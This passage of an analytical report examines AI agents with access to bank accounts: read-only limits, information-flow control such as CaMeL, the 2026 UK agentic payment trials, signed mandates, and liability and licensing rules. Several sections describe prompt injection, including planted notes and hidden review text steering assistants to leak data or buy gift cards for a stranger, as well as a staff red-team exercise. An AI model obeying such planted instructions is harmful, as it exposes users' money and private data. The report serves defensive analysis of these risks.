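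Each connection looks modest when the user approves it, and no bank can see the combined data because each sees only its own. The profile can also include other people. One of OpenAI's examples of a "financial memory", a fact that ChatGPT keeps for later conversations, is that the user still owes her parents money. Her parents did not agree to have that fact kept. A bank cannot prevent any of this by refusing payment orders, just as it could not stop an aggregator from reselling the records.

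An assistant that asked for less data would pose less risk. One that only plans next month's budget might need just three months of totals by category, without dates or payees. It could not then tell the customer which payment caused a jump in spending, so she might share totals by default and allow access to the details for a single question.

### What the split still achieves

The strongest reason for limiting an agent to read access is that it prevents the quickest kind of loss. If the 500 assistants that followed the stranger's note could each pay up to $800 without asking the customer, he could collect $400,000 in a day. With read-only access, he gets 500 transaction histories and still has to phone each customer, pose as her bank and persuade her to pay. Some customers will refuse, and some banks will notice something odd about the transfer.

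A limit on payments is also much easier to check than a limit on a model's behaviour. A tester can send a payment order with the assistant's token and see whether the bank or aggregator refuses it. The result doesn't depend on how the order is worded or which version of the model is running. To show that a model won't follow planted instructions, the tester would need thousands of attempts, and a new attack or a model update could make the result out of date.

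Most customers seem to want this limit. PYMNTS's *Plaid Teams With Google for AI-Powered Personal Finance* (2026) reports that 16% of people surveyed between July and September were interested in letting AI manage their money directly, down from 20% a year earlier. Among the heaviest users of AI, 41% were interested. People may change their minds once assistants that can make payments become familiar.

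A label saying that an assistant can't touch a user's money can also mislead. Someone who reads it may link every account she has and connect her email too. "Cannot pay" would be more accurate, because it describes only what the restriction prevents.

### Tracking where data may go

An alternative, called information-flow control, is to restrict where data may go after the agent has read it. The software labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it, and checks the label whenever the agent tries to use a tool.

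*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes a system called CaMeL, which works roughly as follows. Suppose the customer asks her assistant to email her accountant the total she spent on train fares this year.

1. One model sees only her request. It writes a short program that fetches the transactions, picks out the train fares, adds them up, finds the accountant's address in her contacts and sends the email.
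2. Another model, which has no tools, reads the transactions and picks out the fares. A planted note could confuse it about which payments were fares, but cannot add a step to the program.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps a label on every value, including the total and the address.
4. Before the email leaves, the software checks the labels against a policy. If the address came from her contacts, the email goes. If it came from a payment note, the software blocks it or asks her.

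CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. The drop of seven percentage points is modest, given that the limit doesn't rely on the model's judgement. Microsoft researchers published a related system, FIDES, in the same year.

In the fertility example, a label on the account data would stop the search query before it was sent. The software could instead send a general query about loans for treatment, or show the customer the exact words and ask for approval. Flow control can therefore prevent a disclosure that a read-only limit would allow. It would also let an agent read untrusted email and private accounts in one session, provided that anything derived from the accounts could go only where the policy allowed.

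The weakness of flow control is that someone has to write the policy. If the policy is too strict, it interrupts the customer constantly, and a person who approves twenty requests a day stops reading them. Flow control also does little about false advice. The forged message about the landlord's bank misleads the customer without any data leaving the conversation. Labels help only if the software shows her that the new account number came from an email and not from her bank.

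Flow control also depends on the assistant company to enforce it. The bank can refuse a payment order, but the labels are inside the company's systems, where neither the bank nor the customer can see them. It is similarly hard for them to check whether a company follows PSD2's rule that it may use data only for the requested service. An outside auditor could test flow control more easily than a promise about data use, by checking whether the software blocks labelled values. But the company would have to allow the test, which might not cover its own employees and model-training systems.

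Experts outside finance also want finer permissions. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked frameworks for AI agent permissions third among the most important areas of work. The paper discloses that one contributor co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents, and that the paper was independently reviewed.

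A company could adopt a cruder version today by keeping account data and outside communication in separate sessions. ChatGPT's temporary chats already have no access to linked accounts, though OpenAI separates them for a different purpose. A finance session would do the reverse, reading the accounts but having no ability to search the web, open email or load outside images. The customer could ask it what she pays for electricity, but to compare that with other offers she would have to type the figure into another chat, which would then receive one number instead of two years of transactions.

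## AI agents that pay: mandates, pilots and rules in 2026

An assistant that can only read account data leaves every payment to the customer. In autumn 2026, two groups of British companies each let an AI agent make a payment, one for a charity donation and the other for a pizza order. Both trials ran in FCA testing programmes, but nearly everything known about them comes from the companies involved, which sell the payment services they were testing. According to GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), the regulator will publish its evaluation of the testing group that included the donation trial in the first quarter of 2027.

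### A donation set up in a chat

In September 2026 GoCardless collected a donation for the anti-poverty charity Trussell that a donor had arranged in conversation with an AI agent. GoCardless (2026) called it the UK's first payment of this kind between bank accounts. *What we learned building the UK’s first agentic bank payment* (GoCardless, 2026) explains the process.

1. The donor asks the agent about the charity and picks a monthly amount from a menu of £5, £10 or £15.
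2. The agent calls a tool on a GoCardless server, which opens a GoCardless form inside the chat window.
3. The donor types her name, address and account number into the form and confirms.
4. GoCardless sets up the Direct Debit and sends the agent a short status message, such as "payer confirmed".

The agent never received the donor's bank details or held a token. The token that identifies the business to GoCardless stays on the business's side, outside the text the model receives, and a second, short-lived token works only in the form. GoCardless fixed the amounts before the conversation began, so nothing typed into the chat could change £5 to £500. *How we collected the UK’s first agentic account-to-account payment with Trussell* (2026), written by GoCardless in September, describes the agent as driving the capture of bank details, but the engineers' account from November is more specific.

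The donor's bank didn't enforce a spending limit, because Direct Debits don't normally have one. The Direct Debit Guarantee protected her instead. In October GoCardless added one-off payments, which payers approve in their own banking apps.

GoCardless also invited its staff to try to break the agent. In almost 400 conversations they fed it nonsense, invented emergencies and posed as colleagues, and each time it refused or returned to the subject of donations. This is weak evidence about rare failures, because even if one attempt in 133 succeeded on average, there would be about a 5% chance that 400 independent attempts all failed. The design is more reassuring than the test, since even a fooled agent would have had no bank details to disclose and no way to change the amount.

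### Nine pizzas under a capped mandate

In November, a Papa John's AI agent paid for nine pizzas from a customer's bank account. Tech.eu's *Papa John’s pizza order first UK cardless payment by AI agent* (2026) reports that this was the first use of Lloyds' variable recurring payments interface with an AI agent.

The customer had linked a bank account to a Papa John's account and set up a mandate. According to The Paypers, the customer sets limits per merchant or per period and approves the mandate in the banking app. The bank checks every payment the agent requests and declines any that exceeds the limits. In TechRadar's *Nine Papa John's pizzas, no credit card*, the customer told the agent about the occasion and any dietary needs, the agent suggested what to buy, the group confirmed the order, and the agent paid.

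| | Trussell donation | Papa John's order |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent held | No bank details and no token | No banking password; the ability to request payments under the mandate |
| What the bank checked | No spending limit | Each payment against the customer's limits |
| What a person approved | The amount and the Direct Debit, in a form | The mandate, in the banking app, and later the order |

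Both agents worked for the seller. Neither trial tested an assistant that shops for a customer across many businesses, which is a harder case because the assistant reads text from all of them. A seller's agent has a different problem, because the seller controls the software that suggests purchases and profits when the customer buys more.

Restaurant payments are also not among the first uses of the payment scheme that British banks and payment companies launched in June. A chain that wanted to copy the trial would need banks to agree to it separately, or have to wait until the scheme is extended to shops.

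### Google's signed mandates

The bank in the pizza trial knew the customer's limits but not what she had asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record that request. In the version Google published in September 2025, a "mandate" is a digital record of the customer's instruction with her cryptographic signature. Any later change to the record invalidates the signature, as with the certificates that companies show to European banks.

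Suppose a customer asks her assistant to find running shoes, and she is there to approve the purchase.

1. The assistant finds a pair for £80. The shop draws up a cart with the item, the price and the delivery details, and signs it.
2. Her phone shows her the cart. She approves it, for example with her fingerprint, and the phone adds her signature. This is the cart mandate.
3. The payment provider receives a payment mandate, a separate record which shows that an AI agent took part and whether the customer was present.

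If she wants the assistant to buy something later without her, she signs an intent mandate in advance. It might cover one pair of running shoes in her size, for no more than £90, before the end of the month. The assistant can buy when it finds a match, and a shop that is unsure whether its offer fits can ask for her confirmation.

The shop can verify that the signature is hers, that nobody has altered the cart, and that the price is within her limit. The payment provider can see that the payment is backed by a signed instruction. Neither can verify that the assistant chose well. If a planted review leads it to buy a poor £89 pair from a dishonest seller, the purchase still satisfies every signed term.

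### A signature compared with a limit at the bank

Unlike a bank's limit, a signed mandate can describe the goods to be bought. A bank enforcing a £300 monthly cap would let the assistant spend the money on anything the named payee sells. An intent mandate for running shoes gives the shop a reason to refuse an order for gift cards, and gives the customer evidence in a dispute if the shop accepts the order.

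The bank's advantage is that every payment from the account passes through it, so it can keep a running total. Suppose a faulty assistant presents the same intent mandate to two shops within a second. Each shop sees a valid signature and a price below £90, and neither knows about the other order. The signature alone can't prevent the duplicate purchase, so someone who sees both orders has to stop one of them.

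*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the technology company ChainIT, proposes a remedy. The agent's credential lets it gather information and propose a payment, but the payment system must reject that credential as authority to pay. Before any money moves, separate software sets aside part of the budget and issues a single-use credential for that exact payment, so two simultaneous orders can't both use the last £90. The paper describes a product its authors sell, so its claims need outside testing, but the double spending it describes is a real weakness of any spending limit without a central running total.

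The two methods work well together because the bank can enforce the total spending limit while the signed instruction limits what the money can buy. GoCardless says it is exploring AP2.

### What hostile text can cost under a £300 cap

Suppose a customer lets her shopping assistant pay an online shop up to £100 at a time and £300 per calendar month. The assistant reads a product review containing hidden instructions to buy gift cards and email them to a stranger. The payment limits do not prevent this kind of attack, called prompt injection, but they do limit the loss.

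| Mandate | Most she can lose | Who receives the money |
|---|---|---|
| One named shop | £300 in a month | The shop, which sends the goods wherever the order directs |
| One named shop, attacked on the last day of one month and the first of the next | £600 in two days | The shop |
| Three named shops, £300 each | £900 in a month | The shops |
| One named shop, and she does not notice for a year | £3,600 | The shop |
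| No named payee, which some commercial mandates allow | £300 in a month | Possibly the thief |

A thief who wants cash gains little from a mandate that can pay only a pizza chain, but much more from one with the same cap that can pay a shop selling gift cards. The cap limits each customer's spending, not the thief's total, so 500 deceived assistants could together spend £150,000 in a month.

### Who bears the loss in Britain

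Liability for a payment that an agent initiates depends on how the loss happened, and much of this is untested. In February 2026, *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* in Solicitors Journal noted that no specific guidance covered such liability. GoCardless found after its trial that existing rules were hard to apply to the question because they were written on the assumption that a person gives the instruction.

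If the bank mistakenly pays for an order above the cap, it should refund her. Liability is less clear if the assistant buys £300 of gift cards from the named shop, because every payment matches the terms she approved. The bank would probably treat the payments as authorised, so she would bear the loss at first. She could argue that she consented to paying for her own orders and not a stranger's, but the bank had no way to tell them apart.

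She could then turn to the shop. If the shop's own agent placed the order, she has a good argument that she never ordered the goods, and the shop controls the software that failed. If her own assistant placed it, the shop can reply that it received a normal order from software she had chosen. The Competition and Markets Authority confirmed in March 2026 that existing consumer law applies to purchases through agents, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. That law includes a right to cancel within 14 days for most goods bought online. The right doesn't cover fresh food and is of little use once the goods have gone to a stranger. Al Bayan's *9 قطع بيتزا تدخل تاريخ الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that TrueLayer's chief executive, Francesco Simoneschi, also says buyers keep their usual protection when an order goes wrong.

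If the mandate names no payee and the money goes to the thief, the British reimbursement rule for scams might apply. But the thief deceived her software, not her, and it is unsettled whether the rule covers that. Even if it does, her bank may deduct an excess of up to £100, so she could get back as little as £200 of the £300.

If she pays by Direct Debit instead, the Guarantee covers the payee's errors, and the payee ends up bearing the loss.

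Her last resort is a claim against the assistant's maker, whose terms may leave her responsible for her own financial decisions. But in a YouGov survey of 2,184 British adults commissioned by GoCardless (2026), 44% thought the agent's provider should put a payment mistake right, while 22% thought the payer should be accountable because she gave permission. Card companies have started to compete on who covers such mistakes. The Payments Association lists an American Express service from April 2026 that includes purchase protection for agents.

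### Does the assistant's maker need a licence?

Suppose a customer in the EU tells an assistant to pay her electricity bill from whichever of her accounts has enough money. The assistant has to check the balances of several accounts and then send a payment order.

Reading account data is an account information service, and starting a payment is a payment initiation service. Neither definition in the European Union directive depends on how the service decides what to do, so both apply even when a language model picks the account. The exclusion for technical suppliers in Article 3(j) covers neither service. A developer that connects its assistant directly to banks would therefore need to register to read accounts and obtain authorisation to initiate payments.

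The maker can avoid this by leaving the regulated work to a licensed company. The customer deals with that company, which holds the token, collects the data or sends the order, and is accountable to the bank. The assistant passes on her request much as a web browser would. This comparison is convincing when she has chosen the payee and the amount, but weaker when the assistant chooses both and she sees only the result, because the maker then supplies much of what she would call the payment service. The maker could also register as an agent of the licensed company. PSD2 defines an agent as a natural or legal person who acts for a payment institution, so the maker can be one but its software can't.

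A maker might also try to rely on the exclusion in Article 3(b), which covers payments through a commercial agent authorised by agreement to conclude purchases on behalf of only the payer or only the payee. An assistant that buys for its user is a little like such an agent, but a maker that takes commission from shops would struggle to show that it acts only for the buyer. It is also doubtful that the exclusion was meant for a company that sends orders to banks.

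British law kept the same two services, and the FCA has taken a similar position. On 24 November 2026 it published guidance for companies planning agentic products, which The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* summarises. The FCA said that companies should look at what their agents actually do, and that calling a business a technology provider does not remove the need for authorisation. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* reports that the guidance coincided with the British launch of Muse, a personal agent from Meta that can make online purchases, though the FCA did not name any company.

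### Can an agent's purchase skip authentication?

European law does not require strong customer authentication for a payment that the payee starts, such as a monthly charge to a stored card. Shops and makers of AI assistants would like agents' purchases to count as such payments, because the customer is often absent when the agent buys.

Berryman (2026), in *An agent’s purchase is not an MIT*, argues that the PSR would not allow it. (MIT stands for merchant-initiated transaction, the card industry's name for these payments.) Berryman, who works in payment authentication, relies on three provisions of the position the Council adopted in October 2026:

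- Article 3(67) defines the category. The payee must trigger the payment, under a mandate that the payer gave to the payee. A customer who says "buy me this" has triggered the payment herself, and her mandate typically goes to the assistant and not to the shop.
- Article 91(2) lifts the check only if the payment happens "without any interaction or involvement of the payer".
- Article 91(3) requires strong customer authentication when a customer sets up a mandate with a merchant remotely and her payment provider takes part.

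The wording of Article 91(2) supports his reading in the ordinary case, since a customer who asks for a coat is clearly involved in buying it. It also fits current law. PSD2 doesn't define the category, but the EBA has said in a published Q&A on the rule that a payment doesn't qualify if the payer has to do something specific to trigger it.

Standing instructions are the hardest case to classify. Suppose that in January a customer tells her assistant to buy printer ink whenever the price drops below £20, and it buys some in March while she is asleep. PSD2's definition of a payment transaction distinguishes payments initiated "by the payer or on his behalf" from those initiated by the payee. The assistant acts on her behalf when it follows her instruction, so the purchase falls in the first group, even though a shop could say that she was not involved because she did nothing that day. Berryman's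 point about the mandate leads to the same result, because the customer gave the mandate to the assistant.

His argument still allows a standing agreement with the shop itself. If the customer authorises a shop to send ink every three months and charge her for it, the shop triggers each payment, whether or not it uses an AI agent to do so. Labelling a purchase as merchant-initiated is not enough. Berryman notes that the authentication messages card companies exchange can carry a code for an agent's purchase, but the code only records the sender's description.

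The Solicitors Journal article suggests three other ways an agent's purchase could go through without a new check. The customer could authenticate once when she sets up the agent, the agent could use a token derived from that check, or the customer could add the shop to her list of trusted payees. British variable recurring payments already rely on the trusted list. The EU exemption for trusted payees has no cap on the amount, so an agent that can pay a trusted shop with no bank limit would be riskier than one with a capped mandate.

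### What the British authorities have planned

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to study how AI could change consumer finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, found the overall regulatory framework sound and made seven recommendations, including to "enable the foundations for agentic finance". Mills thinks full autonomy is unlikely to suit the current rules or public opinion. He also warns that if many agents move their customers' savings to the best rate at the same moment, money could flow continuously between banks and change how they price their products, a risk that no customer's cap would address.

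An annex summarised by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out six things that agentic finance needs: data, identity, authorisation, payments, liability, and supervision. Customers would need a way to give an agent limited, revocable authority that others can verify, and Britain has no standard way to do this across companies. The payment rules still assume that a person approves. Without a workable system of liability, firms are likely to insist on human approval anyway.

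A separate industry plan, the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026), appeared on 14 July. Pinsent Masons reports that it rates a "trust framework" for agentic payments as a high priority. According to GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026), the framework is meant to cover legal liability when agents transact, checks on an agent's identity, and standards for machines to authenticate each other. The UK government (2026) accepted the plan's recommendations for government, which commits it to work on the framework but doesn't set a date for one. According to Freshfields, the plan treats the Treasury's consultation on payment services, published the same day, as an opportunity to establish the framework.

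The FCA announced its plans for agentic finance on 19 October, in a speech by Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the regulator will work with industry, other regulators and leading AI companies to develop a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The FCA will also extend its rules on reporting major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses. Six days earlier, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, had told a parliamentary committee that the priority was to use the FCA's existing powers fully.

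Until the framework exists, each bank has to decide for itself. In its November guidance, the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank could reasonably refuse, and customers' assistants would then be able to pay from some accounts but not others.

### Graded delegation or approval every time

Mills describes five roles for the person as AI takes on more of the work. GoCardless has matched each with a payment.

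| Person's role | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | Pays each bill herself |
| Collaborator | Sets up a Direct Debit once |
| Consultant | Decides after the AI points out a cheaper provider |
| Approver | Approves a payment that the AI has prepared |
| Observer | Monitors recurring payments that the AI makes within her limits |

The Trussell donor was an approver. The pizza customer approved the order but had already delegated the payment, so that trial falls between the last two roles.

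The FCA and the payment companies favour moving along this scale gradually. In April, Rusu (2026) said in *Supporting fintech in the next phase of innovation* that customers "will encode our preferences, permissions and constraints" instead of clicking "buy". GoCardless compares agents with contactless cards, which started with low limits that rose as people came to trust them. Banks also want room to experiment, and their trade body, UK Finance (2025), asked regulators not to introduce more rules or guidance prematurely. GoCardless and TrueLayer earn money when agents pay from bank accounts, which is a reason to discount their optimism.

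The opposing view is that a customer has consented reliably only if she approved the particular payment. Dynamic linking, the European rule that ties each approval to an amount and a payee, follows the same logic. A customer who sees "£100, gift cards" on her phone can stop an attack that a £300 cap would let through. Many customers want this control. In GoCardless's own research, 64% of consumers were open to AI managing their recurring payments if they kept control over limits or final approval, and 45% chose approval of every payment as a condition for trust, the most common choice. *Event Roundup* (2026), from the industry body techUK, puts the share comfortable with fully autonomous decisions at about 2%. Mills reports that one adult in five is open to AI making decisions for them, a higher figure that probably reflects a looser question.

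When people must approve everything, they stop reading requests that arrive many times a day. Panellists at techUK's event called human oversight non-negotiable but said checking every step becomes impossible at scale. Approval also doesn't protect a customer who trusts a false invoice that her assistant has repeated.

It is probably better to ask for approval when something changes. In ChainIT's design, the agent acts alone within its granted authority, but a person must approve the exact payment with a biometric check if the payee is new, the destination has changed or the value is higher. GoCardless's research suggests that customers would accept a similar division, since they were far more comfortable with AI adjusting, pausing or cancelling existing payments than with AI setting up new mandates. Under such a rule, the customer's assistant could reorder printer ink from her usual shop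 without asking. It would need her fingerprint to buy gift cards for a stranger only if the software also treated a new delivery address as a change. Her bank cannot see that address, so the shop or the assistant's maker would have to enforce this check.
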